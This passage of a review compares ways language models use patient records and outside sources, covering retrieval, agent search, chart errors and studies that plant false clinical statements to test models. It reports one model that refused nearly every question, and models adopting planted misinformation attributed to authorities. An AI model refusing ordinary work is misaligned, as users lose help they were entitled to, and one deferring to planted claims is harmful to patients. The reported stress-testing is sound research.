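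On answerable questions, average accuracy was 44.8% with the full history and 63.1% with the mix. Most of that gap comes from technical failures. With the full history, Mistral gave a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions, and the rest counted as wrong. Qwen's context window was too short for the typical history. For the other two models, which could fit every history, the mix raised accuracy by only about two points, from 52.1% to 54.1% for Llama and from 63.3% to 65.4% for GLM-4. A good search seems to have done about as well as the full text with a fifth of the tokens.

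Giving the model only recent notes is much riskier. When GLM-4 was given only recent sessions, its accuracy was 83.8% if the evidence was in one of the last three sessions and 39.8% if it was more than 20 sessions back. With the mix, its accuracy on evidence that far back was 59.6%.

How much a search retrieves also matters. On records of more than 8,000 tokens, AlMannaa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 62.5 for correctness with all the notes, 60.4 with five retrieved passages and 73.5 with 15, close to the 74.2 it scored with only the relevant notes.

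They also found signs that the better method depends on the question. Search gave the better answer for 61.7% of 47 questions about matters such as discharge instructions or mental state, and the full record did for 27.7%. For 41 questions about change over time, the full record was better in 53.7% and search in 36.6%. Cutting a history into passages would plausibly make change over time harder to follow, but the full record's lead on these questions was only 22 to 15. Cahoon and colleagues saw almost no such difference. When a question needed evidence from several encounters, recall fell by 0.12 with recent notes and by 0.13 with search by meaning.

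The greater danger of search is that it can miss the decisive note without any sign of the error, because the software returns a set number of passages whether or not the right one is among them. Suppose a nursing note gives the current weight of the 82-year-old woman on apixaban as 58 kg but doesn't mention the drug, while an old cardiology letter about her apixaban gives her weight as 64 kg. A search for "Is her apixaban dose right?" will probably find the letter and may well miss the nursing note. Even with the dosing rule supplied, the model would then count one criterion instead of two and approve twice the labeled dose. A model reading the whole chart would have both weights, though it could still pick the wrong one.

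A clinician also can't count on the model to notice that something is missing. Akinrele and colleagues included 286 questions with a premise that the history didn't support. The models rejected the premise or declined to answer in 14.8% of cases with the full history, and in only 33.5% with the best of the other inputs. Larger models may do better, but a confident answer based on a search is weak evidence that the search found everything.

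### Searching in steps

An agent, here a model that can call software tools repeatedly, can base each search on the results of the last. The agent in *ObGynLongBench* has three tools. One returns an overview of the patient, another searches the record by meaning and returns five to ten passages, and the last submits the answer. The agent reads the question and the overview, then searches as many times as necessary within a limit of 20 turns. An agent like this could search directly for the apixaban patient's weight, but only if it had identified weight as relevant.

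Xiang and colleagues compared this agent with five other ways of using the same full histories. The figures are averages over three Qwen3.5 models.

| How the model uses the history | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it directly | 59.6% | 30,951 |
| Searches once | 58.9% | 4,308 |
| Searches once, favouring recent records | 59.2% | 4,089 |
| Summarises it week by week | 57.9% | 61,968 |
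| Reads it as page images | 52.7% | 11,433 |
| Searches in steps as an agent | 64.2% | 35,786 |

The agent gained 4.6 points over direct reading. The same three models averaged 75.1% when given the key evidence, so the agent closed about 30% of the gap between direct reading and that score. A single search did about as well as direct reading while using a seventh of the tokens. The weekly summaries did particularly badly on questions that needed older evidence, at 51.7% against 56.4% for direct reading. The model writes most of those summaries before it receives the question, so it can't choose details to fit the question.

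The gains from an agent have been smaller with stronger models. *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,800 tasks that involved predicting risks or the next events in a patient's care. It scored answers by F1, which penalises both extra and missing items. The baseline input was up to 100 events from the previous 24 hours. Compared with that baseline, an agent that could search the whole record raised the score by 2.2 points for Opus 5 and 1.5 for Sol. Putting up to 100,000 tokens of the record directly into the prompt raised it by 0.8 and 1.9 points, so Sol did at least as well without the agent. The agent was more useful on records of more than 250,000 tokens, which didn't fit in the prompt. On those records, it beat the direct method by 2.1 points for Opus 5 and 1.3 for Sol.

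A single search can also miss the evidence needed for a prediction, because the question may not resemble that evidence. In *EHR-RAG*, GPT-5 predicted whether patients would have a long hospital stay. Its accuracy was 69.4% using the most recent events, 68.2% using one ordinary search, and 74.1% using a method designed for patient records. In this method, the model checks after each search whether it has enough evidence and, if not, writes a new query for one missing item. It also searches separately for evidence for and against a long stay. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points without the repeated searches and by 3.5 points without the separate searches for and against.

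Searching in steps doesn't always help. Cahoon and colleagues built an agent for their Stanford questions, and with Claude Opus 4.7 its recall was 0.08 lower than when the model read the recent notes instead. The drop was largest, at 0.20, on questions that spanned several encounters. The agent's design may partly explain this. It searched by keyword and saw only the first 100 characters of each matching note until it opened one, whereas the agent in *ObGynLongBench* searched by meaning and received whole passages. Cahoon and colleagues' agent could also stop whenever it had an answer, and with Opus it typically stopped after three steps, in charts with hundreds of notes.

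## What happens when the record is incomplete, out of date or wrong?

A record-only system can report the chart accurately and still be wrong about the patient. Checking the answer against the chart won't catch a mistake copied from it. A model that strictly followed a rule against using outside knowledge would also have no basis for questioning an entry unless another entry contradicted it.

Many chart errors have ordinary causes, such as a nurse typing 68 when the scale showed 58, a doctor copying last year's medication list into this year's note, or a patient forgetting to mention a drug from another clinic. AI note-taking tools, which usually draft a note from the conversation during a visit, also introduce errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from model-written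 notes. The rate of hallucinations (content with no basis in the original data) was 1.47%, and the rate of omissions was 3.45%. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have affected the patient's diagnosis or management.

At those rates, ten notes of 40 sentences each would contain about six made-up sentences, two or three of them serious. The figures cover 18 experimental set-ups, some presumably worse than anything a hospital would use, and clinicians are supposed to correct a draft before signing it. The rate in signed notes should therefore be lower, but how much lower depends on how carefully busy clinicians read the drafts.

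Uncorrected errors in the record become input for later models. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) points out that as notes accumulate, models read text that other models wrote, which could amplify repetition and mistakes. Suppose a drafting tool wrongly adds heart failure to a visit note. A record-only system then includes heart failure in a summary, correctly citing the note, and a clinician pastes the summary into the next note. Two notes now support the diagnosis, and a reader can't tell from the text that the second came from the first.

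### Four routes from the record to a wrong answer

Sometimes the missing fact is in another institution's files. In the lymph node biopsy case from the ChatEHR pilot, the tool found an outside diagnosis that the people working on the case didn't have, and that diagnosis changed the course of the pathology work-up. The tool did this without adding any medical knowledge.

Without the outside record, ChatEHR's correct answer would have been that the chart didn't name the type of cancer. This could easily have happened. According to Shah and colleagues, the team added records from other health systems during the pilot, in response to users' feedback, and many sessions still run without them. Users soon wanted scanned documents too, and many letters from elsewhere arrive in that form. The biopsy is one user's success story, so it can't show how often an outside record changes a diagnosis, and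 nobody would have noticed the cases where one was missing.

A value can also be correct when someone records it and wrong by the time a model reads it. In a variation on the earlier example, the 82-year-old woman on apixaban weighs 58 kg, but the only weight in her chart is 64 kg, recorded two years ago. Her age still meets one of the label's three criteria for the lower dose, but her creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL doesn't meet another, and the outdated weight makes it appear that she doesn't meet the third.

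A strict record-only system will list her age, weight, creatinine and dose, and every item will match the chart. A combined system will do more harm because it will also apply the label's dosing rule to the wrong weight. It will find that she meets only one criterion for the lower dose and conclude that the label's dose is 5 mg twice daily, with a link to the chart for her weight and to section 2.1 for the rule. A doctor who opens both links will find that they support the answer, and the woman will keep taking twice the dose that the label gives for her real weight.

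A better answer would be that her last recorded weight was 64 kg two years ago, that a weight of 60 kg or less would halve the dose, and that someone should weigh her before relying on the old figure. To write this, the model needs the date from the chart and the 60 kg threshold from the label or its training. A record-only system can supply only the date, but it should routinely give the date of anything that changes.

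No single age limit would work for every value, because creatinine can double within days in an acute illness, weight usually changes over months, and blood group stays the same. Loading less of the chart can even help by accident. If the doctor had selected only the past year in ChatEHR's menu, the model would have found no weight and should have reported it as missing, which is safer than answering 64 kg.

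A false entry is harder to spot than an old one, because its date looks fine. If a nurse weighs a woman today and types 68 kg by mistake, the number in the chart is recent, specific and plausible. A model that reads her earlier weights of 59 and 58 kg can catch the mistake by noticing the sudden gain of 10 kg. It will miss the mistake if it is told to use the latest value or if a search returns only today's note.

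Missing information causes a different problem because it is ambiguous. An empty allergy list might mean that someone asked and the patient has no allergies. It might also mean that nobody asked, that the reaction is recorded in another hospital's letter, or that the clinician didn't load the note describing it. Clinicians often enter "no known drug allergies" to show that somebody asked, but that entry doesn't cover reactions that happened after it was made.

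A model summarising an empty allergy list should write that the chart lists no allergies. "She has no allergies" is an unsupported claim, although it is shorter and reads better. Unlike the shorter version, the accurate one gives a doctor a reason to ask the patient about allergies before prescribing penicillin. ChatEHR's prompt favours the accurate version because it instructs the model to report missing information as missing.

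Models do not reliably point out such gaps when a question assumes that the information exists. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, tested this with published case reports. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write questions that sounded relevant but that the report couldn't answer, such as one asking for the result of a scan the report never mentions. The correct response is that the report contains no such result. Other questions contained invented details, including one that asked for a tumour's "CRHI", an index that doesn't exist, and how it should guide treatment.

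A second model graded each answer against a list of criteria that physicians had reviewed. The share of criteria that answers failed ranged from 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.4% for Qwen3-235B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 34.6% and GPT-4.1 at 53.3%. Gemini's lead is somewhat suspect because it had written the questions. The rates also combine several kinds of trap, so they don't measure how often a model states as fact something the record doesn't mention. Unlike a record-only prompt, the instructions to answer from current guidelines and evidence encouraged the models to go beyond the report.

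### Do models notice false entries?

In two studies, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, directly tested how models handle false statements by planting them and observing the response.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 short patient cases for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. Each case contained one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition, and physicians checked the cases. The team tested six models with default settings, with a cautionary prompt, and with temperature at zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable words. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail, for example by explaining a disease that doesn't exist.

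When a case contained a false detail, models hallucinated in 50% to 82% of cases. Cautioning the models lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature setting made no significant difference. Shorter versions of the cases, with the same medical content in fewer words, produced slightly more hallucinations than the longer versions, so long text alone doesn't explain why models missed the false detail.

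Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, and quotes a senior member of the team as saying that it cut the errors "nearly in half". This overstates the average reduction, which was a third, and slightly understates the reduction for GPT-4o. Because every case contained a made-up detail, the experiment couldn't show whether the caution also makes models doubt genuine entries. That would matter a lot in a hospital, where nearly everything in a chart is real, including rare diseases with odd names, and clinicians soon ignore a tool that keeps questioning them.

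Reminders seem to help in other tasks too. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a later Mount Sinai-led experiment with 20 models. Brief safety reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and they helped 19 of the models. The experiment tested responses to prepared clinical instructions, so it doesn't show that the models got better at spotting false entries.

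A caution of this kind is hard to reconcile with a record-only prompt. To recognise a made-up disease, a model has to draw on its training about which diseases exist. If it took an instruction to use nothing outside the notes literally, it would have to treat the invented disease as real. A designer could make an exception that lets the model use its training to flag a suspicious entry but not to answer the question. Omar and colleagues compared their caution with default settings, not with a record-only instruction, so their results can't show how well this exception would work.

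Made-up diseases are also an extreme case. The second study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used falsehoods closer to those a real chart might contain. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real, de-identified hospital discharge notes. The researchers also used 140 pieces of misinformation from social media and a set of invented cases. Although the basic prompt asked the models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, they accepted the false claim in nearly a third of the basic prompts.

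The acceptance rate varied greatly with the type of text. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports a rate of 46.1% for the discharge notes, 8.9% for posts from Reddit, a discussion site, and a low rate for the invented cases as well. One altered discharge note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

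Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* quotes a senior researcher as saying that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% doesn't establish this, because the two sets contained different false claims. The social media set included a claim about rectal garlic, which a model could reject however it was written. Advice to avoid citrus fruit before a blood test is much milder and sounds like something a hospital might say.

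Better evidence comes from presenting the same claim with different wording, since any change in acceptance must then come from the wording. The models accepted the claim more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician with extensive experience had confirmed it. When the prompt added that many people supported it, acceptance fell to about one in eight. Charts consist almost entirely of statements by clinicians, so they contain the kind of endorsement that made the models less sceptical.

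GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements overall, while Gemma-3-4b-it, which is small enough to run on a laptop, accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. Some medically trained models did significantly worse than GPT-4o. Another medical model, MediPhi, scored 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Mount Sinai's announcement puts the study at nine models and more than a million prompts, but Dennstädt puts it at 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

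These percentages are not rates of harm. Avoiding citrus before a blood test is pointless but safe, while relying on cold milk could delay treatment for someone who is bleeding. The percentages may also understate how often false recommendations get through in ordinary use. A doctor who asks a record-only system to summarize the discharge plan hasn't asked it to look for mistakes, so a faithful summary will include the advice about milk.

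### Newer models

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer, stronger models than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, are better at resisting false statements. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each wrong answer to 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, a model wrote a plausible false sentence supporting that answer. A sentence might change the threshold at which a treatment applies or invent an exception to a rule. The tested models then answered each question twice, once as written and once with a single false sentence added.

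When the text contained a false sentence, average accuracy across 11 model set-ups fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been correct, 51.5% became wrong, and most of those switched to the option the false sentence supported. GPT-5.4 with a medium reasoning setting lost 36.1% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a high reasoning setting had scored slightly better on the original questions, at 83.5%, but lost 65.0%. A high score on medical questions is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will keep to the right answer when the text it is given is wrong.

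The stated source of the false sentence also mattered in this test. When it was attributed to an authority such as a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure, models abandoned 69.5% of their correct answers. This fits the Mount Sinai finding about senior clinicians, which came from a different test with older models.

The test may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that in 84.3% of them the original answer was still correct after the added sentence. In the rest, a model may have had a reason to change its answer. Exam questions are also short, so one false sentence makes up much more of the input than it would in a chart of 120,000 tokens. But a record-only system is supposed to treat the chart's statements as highly authoritative, and the authoritative statements did the most damage in this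 test.

### Would an outside source catch the mistake?

A system that can look things up should be able to catch a made-up test or a dangerous instruction in the chart by checking it against a guideline or drug label.

For false statements about medicine, this is at least partly right. Zhou and colleagues ran a second version of their test in which they gave the model one sentence supporting each option, true for the correct answer and false for the rest. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added sentences, but only because other answers improved while 18.7% of the previously correct ones became wrong. The stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10% of their previously correct answers, and some of the open and medical models lost up to 52.0%.

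This recovery may overstate how well models would handle false information in clinical use. With a sentence for every option, the false claims contradicted one another as well as the truth, and that alone could have made the models less likely to accept them. A clinical system would more often have one false chart entry and one relevant guideline passage, a combination that neither version of the test included. The true sentence was also always present, whereas in practice a search has to find it and the sources have to be right.

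Some false statements are easier to check against sources than others. A made-up index like the CRHI won't appear in any reliable source, so a search for its exact name will return nothing, which is a clear warning. A search by meaning is less helpful because it may return text about a real index with a similar purpose. A prescription above the labeled maximum contradicts a sentence on the drug's label. The advice about cold milk is harder to check because guidelines mostly describe what to do and don't list every useless remedy. A system that treats the lack of a contradiction as approval will accept that advice.

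Medical sources can't correct errors or gaps in the facts about a particular patient. The woman's recorded weight of 64 kg is wrong, but it is a normal weight and the apixaban label gives a dose for it, so consulting the label can only make the system more confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, the penicillin label warns against giving the drug to people who are allergic to it, but it doesn't show that this patient has an allergy nobody recorded.

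An outside source can still show which facts need checking. A model given the apixaban label can point out that weight affects the dose and that 64 kg is only 4 kg above the threshold. A record-only system might not mention weight when a doctor asks about the dose. The table separates what an outside source can show from what would settle the question.

| Fault in the record | What an outside source can show | What would settle it |
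|---|---|---|
| A made-up disease, test or index | No reliable source mentions it | Asking whoever wrote the entry |
| An instruction that goes against standard care | The guideline or label contradicts it, if it covers the point | The prescriber's reasons, if there were any |
| A creatinine of 106 mg/dL, from a mix-up of units | The value is impossible | The laboratory's original report |
| A weight of 64 kg from two years ago | Weight affects the dose, with a threshold at 60 kg | Weighing the patient |
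| 68 kg typed instead of 58 | The same | Earlier weights, or weighing her again |
| An allergy that nobody recorded | The drug is dangerous for people with that allergy | Asking the patient or her family |
| A diagnosis held at another hospital | Nothing about this patient | The other hospital's records |

The unit mix-up is the only wrong measurement in the table that can be detected from medical knowledge alone, because no living patient could have that value. A creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL from another patient would look plausible, as would last year's result recorded under today's date.

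Medical knowledge can occasionally reveal a gap in the record. If a chart lists metformin but no diabetes, a drug reference shows that the drug doesn't match the listed conditions, most likely because a diagnosis is missing. But doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions, and the entry may be left over from an old list, so the doctor has reason to ask the patient whether she has diabetes and whether she still takes the tablets. An unrecorded penicillin allergy leaves no similar clue in the chart unless someone once chose an unusual antibiotic because of it.

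## When does retrieval from outside sources make answers more accurate?

An outside source can supply medical knowledge that a model never learned or reproduces inaccurately, but not a weight missing from the patient's record. How much this helps depends on the model's existing knowledge and on whether the search finds the right text.

### What a source can supply

The usual argument for retrieval is that guidance changes after a model's training ends. A hospital can replace an old guideline in its collection within a day, while the model keeps what it learned until its developer retrains it. The argument is sound, but the experiments below provide little evidence of how large this benefit is. The most carefully controlled one used a guideline that was more than four years old when the researchers first tested their models, so its contents could well have been in the training data.

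The case for retrieval is stronger for local protocols, because a hospital's internal manual was probably never in any model's training data. In *Evaluation of a retrieval-augmented generation system*, Fukui, Kawata and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches a Japanese hospital's nuclear medicine manual. They point out that hospitals revise such manuals often, and that retraining a model after each revision is technically and operationally difficult. Better general models will still need retrieval for this, because general medical knowledge doesn't include which scanning protocol one department adopted last month.

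Retrieval also helps with exact numbers. A model can learn from training that a child's dose depends on weight and still produce the wrong dose. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a test involving contrast, the dye that makes organs and vessels visible on a CT scan. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, a small model recommended a total of 5–10 mL. With retrieved guidance, it recommended 22.5–30 mL, or 1.5–2.0 mL per kilogram.

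Retrieval also gives the clinician a named source to check. This is useful even when the answer doesn't change, because a careful doctor would have to look up an unsourced dose anyway. The source helps only if the cited passage supports the claim.

### The early evidence

Almanac, which Zakka and colleagues described in *NEJM AI* in 2024, was an early demonstration that retrieval can make answers more accurate. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) reports that Almanac answered questions from medical specialties more factually and safely than products like ChatGPT and Bing. Also in 2024, Xiong and colleagues released MIRAGE, a benchmark of medical questions, and MedRAG, a set of retrieval tools to test on it. The largest accuracy gain they reported for any model was 18%, and the typical gain was smaller.

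Liu, McCoy and Wright then pooled results from biomedical studies in a 2025 meta-analysis. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, cite its main result as an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

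odds = p / (1 − p)

An odds ratio of 1.35 means that retrieval multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.35. A mediocre model that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. Retrieval would raise those odds to 2.025, which is 66.9% accuracy, a gain of about seven percentage points. A good model that is right 90% of the time would gain just over two points, reaching 92.4%. This conversion simplifies by treating every pooled result as a rate of correct answers.

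Small models still show gains of roughly this size on exam questions. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, tested an 8-billion-parameter medical model on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Its accuracy was 55.5% from memory and 60.5% with passages from medical textbooks. Asking the model to reason step by step without retrieval gave 59.7%, but took almost four times as long to run as the best retrieval set-up. In preliminary tests, textbook passages cut at a fixed number of tokens gave about the same accuracy as no retrieval, so the researchers switched to passages that kept sentences whole and stayed within one section.

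A strong model has much less to gain from retrieval on MedQA. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports 95.84% accuracy for GPT-5, so even a perfect textbook search could add only about four points. Results from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how much retrieval helps a leading model now, at least on questions about standard textbook medicine.

### Switching retrieval on and off

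Almanac and ChatGPT are different systems, so Almanac's better answers could come from something other than retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues' first experiment had the same problem. It compared a version of GPT-5 that could search a guideline with five systems that could not: four open models and ConsensusGPT, a version of GPT-5 that draws on scientific papers. In their second experiment, each model answered the same questions with and without retrieval.

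The questions and reference answers both came from the March 2021 version of the German guideline on oral cavity cancer. Of the 50 questions, 22 asked for facts and 17 asked about the strength of a recommendation or the evidence behind it. Only 11 involved a clinical decision or a patient's case.

In the retrieval condition, software split the 156-page guideline into passages of about 400 tokens, searched them by meaning and keyword, and reranked the results. The answering model received the top five passages and the same standing instructions as before.

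Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers without being told which model had written them or whether that model had used retrieval. It scored accuracy from 1 (completely wrong, or contrary to the guideline) to 5 (completely correct). A score of 3 meant partly correct with key information missing, and 4 meant mostly correct with minor errors. It also flagged hallucinations, defined as claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that included made-up specifics.

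| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Answers with a hallucination, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% → 4% |
| All five | – | +0.64 on average | 42% → 4% |

The average gain was 0.64 points on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The three weaker models gained between 0.72 and 0.94 points. DeepSeek gained 0.36 and GPT-5 gained 0.30, but neither gain was statistically significant.

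Strong models had less room to improve, which explains part of this difference. GPT-5 gained 37% of the 0.82 points available to it, while Mistral gained 59% of its available 1.60 points. With the guideline, all five models scored within 0.14 points of one another, and Mistral scored slightly higher than GPT-5 did without it. When the task is to look something up in a known document, access to the document seems to matter more than the choice of model.

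On a further set of 25 questions, retrieval clearly improved accuracy in every model, not only the weaker ones. The average gain was 1.11 points, with GPT-5 gaining 0.64 and DeepSeek 1.24. The researchers had picked these questions from the guideline's recommendations, so a single passage may have been enough to answer many of them. A strong model can evidently still gain a lot when the question asks for exactly what one document recommends.

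Hallucinations fell sharply in all five models, but the direction of that change is much more certain than the starting rate of 42%. A third of the questions were about how strongly the German guideline recommended something, or on what evidence. Without the guideline, a model can only answer these from its training or guess, and a wrong guess counts as a hallucination even if the treatment advice is sensible. The rate also depended heavily on who checked the answers. In the first experiment, human reviewers flagged only 1.3% of the answers Mistral gave without retrieval, while the judge later flagged 36%, though the written definitions were similar.

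Vollmer and colleagues removed citations from the answers and asked three surgical experts to guess which ones had used the guideline. The experts were right 98.5% of the time, so their ratings weren't blind. The automated judge agreed closely with the experts, but it may have shared their bias. A preference for long answers doesn't explain the higher scores, since retrieval cut the average length from 484 words to 264. After adjustment for length, retrieval still raised accuracy by 0.48 points, and the drop in hallucinations remained large.

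The researchers therefore put more weight on measurements taken directly from the search logs. The search returned the right section among its five passages 92% of the time. Citation groundedness, a measure of whether answers cite places in the retrieved text, rose from zero, the only possible score for a model that received no text, to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. These figures are good evidence that retrieval makes answers easier to check, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate.

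How much retrieval improves accuracy also depends on the search. Searching the guidelines raised DeepSeek's score from 4.08 to 4.44, but when it received the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 with no hallucinations. The search therefore achieved less than half of the possible gain, even though it usually found the right section.

The experiment covered one guideline in one specialty, plus a pilot of 20 questions from a related guideline on jaw disease, where the gain was somewhat larger, at 1.07 points. The collection contained the answer to every question. In practice it often won't, and the experiment can't be used to judge how retrieval affects accuracy in those cases.

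### A small model for private data

Some hospitals won't send patient data to an outside company, so they need a model small enough to run on their own computers. Small models have less medical knowledge, so Wada and colleagues tested whether retrieval could help. They invented 100 consultations about contrast for CT scans and gave them to Llama 3.2, an 11-billion-parameter model, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the model received four passages for each question from a collection of only 66, drawn from radiology guidelines, hospital protocols and other literature.

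One radiologist, who didn't know which system had produced each answer, checked for hallucinations. These included clinically wrong statements that could change a patient's care, as well as omitted contraindications. With retrieval, the rate fell from 8% to zero. One answer produced without retrieval included a warning about nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, which is linked to the contrast used in MRI scans, not to the iodine-based contrast in the question. With retrieval, the answer correctly gave kidney damage as the risk.

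Zero errors in 100 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The test also suited the collection, because radiologists had checked the cases against the same guidelines that supplied much of the collection's content. Still, the radiologist saw marked improvement in 54 cases and minor improvement in another 33, mostly where the question needed a hospital's protocol or recently updated guidance, as expected.

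Three commercial models without retrieval also had no hallucinations in these cases, and the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval. GPT-4o mini's average rank was only slightly better than Llama's (3.21 against 3.54, where 1 is best), but Gemini 2.0 Flash's was far better, at 1.36. A hospital that can use a stronger model under a suitable privacy agreement may gain more from doing so than from adding retrieval to a weak one. A hospital without that option can still make the small model considerably safer by adding retrieval.

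### Choosing where to search

A system that searches the open web has plenty of documents to draw on, but many of them are poor. Masanneck and colleagues measured how much this matters with 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. They asked three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, each question four times. In one condition the assistant could search the whole web, and in the other only the academy's website and the site of its journals. Two neurologists rated the answers without knowing which system or condition had produced them.

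| System | Correct with the open web | Correct with approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence, a medical product that searches biomedical literature, got 82.5% right, so a simple restriction on sources brought a general search assistant up to at least the level of a specialised one. The restriction helped the weakest version of the assistant most. That version's answers were also worse when it cited a news site, blog or general health page. For the strongest version, the type of source cited made no significant difference, perhaps because a more capable model is better at ignoring bad pages.

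These gains are probably close to the best case, because the researchers wrote the questions from the academy's guidelines and then limited the search to the sites that publish them. A doctor asking about a kidney drug would get little from those two sites, and a hospital has to approve its list of sites before it knows what people will ask. The study also compared only ways of searching. It didn't test the models without search, so it can't show whether searching made their answers more accurate than relying on memory alone.

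A retrieved passage can supply a rule, but the model still has to apply it. Case questions remained harder than factual ones for all three versions of Perplexity, even with approved sites. Similarly, in Vollmer and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-5 with the guideline scored 4.46 on easy questions and 3.54 on hard ones, and its lead over the other models was smaller on the hard ones.

Some cases are too unusual for any guideline. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on such cases with a collection of published case reports. Most of the models reached their highest accuracy with the search method that found the right reports most often. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes a system that breaks a radiology question into the possible diagnoses and searches Radiopaedia, a reference site, for evidence on each one.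 Across 25 models, this improved diagnostic accuracy over answering from memory.

### Leading models and commercial products

The evidence that search improves a leading model's answers is mixed. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) collected real questions from patients and families who had contacted a pancreatic cancer helpline, and cancer specialists in training wrote a scoring list for each question. The study tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, with and without web search on 40 questions whose scoring lists required references, where search should have been particularly useful. With search, GPT-5's average score fell from 73.8% to 72.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 66.8% to 63.9%. Neither change was statistically significant, and 40 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Retrieval can also make answers less accurate. *Toward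 trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on antibiotics to prevent heart infection in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two out of three models.

Commercial products built around retrieval have done better. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested how often following an AI system's advice could harm a patient. They used 100 real cases in which Stanford primary care doctors had written to a specialist for advice, with details altered to protect privacy. Expert physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by whether the benefit outweighed the harm. Errors included recommending a harmful action and omitting a necessary one, and counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

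In the July 2026 version of the study, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 general and medical models and four retrieval products for clinicians. Doing nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. The four retrieval products had the lowest rates of potentially severe error. As a group, they also beat the four best general models on a combined score for giving the right advice and avoiding the wrong advice. Their scores fell less when the researchers added details that shouldn't have changed the advice.

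In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and noted that guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction that severe. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a cautious second attempt. Retrieving a passage with the stopping rule might have corrected Gemini's answer, but GPT-5.5 evidently didn't need it.

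This study can't isolate the effect of retrieval because it compares finished products, which also include the companies' own instructions to the models. Those instructions may matter a lot. When the researchers added a prompt asking for complete advice, the general models improved and the retrieval products got worse, probably because the products' built-in instructions already covered this. More than 80% of all severe errors were omissions, which a good checklist in the instructions could reduce without any search. The researchers also tested some clinical products by hand, as a doctor would use them. Where they could compare the two methods, scores were lower by hand than through the automated connection used for the main results, but the tests took place at different times.

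Two vendors have since claimed first place. In *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, Mullie (2026) ranked his own company first, and two weeks later AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) ranked AMBOSS ahead of Doximity. The study itself found no statistically significant differences among the four retrieval products, so buyers have little reason to rely on either claim.

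### Few tests in clinical use

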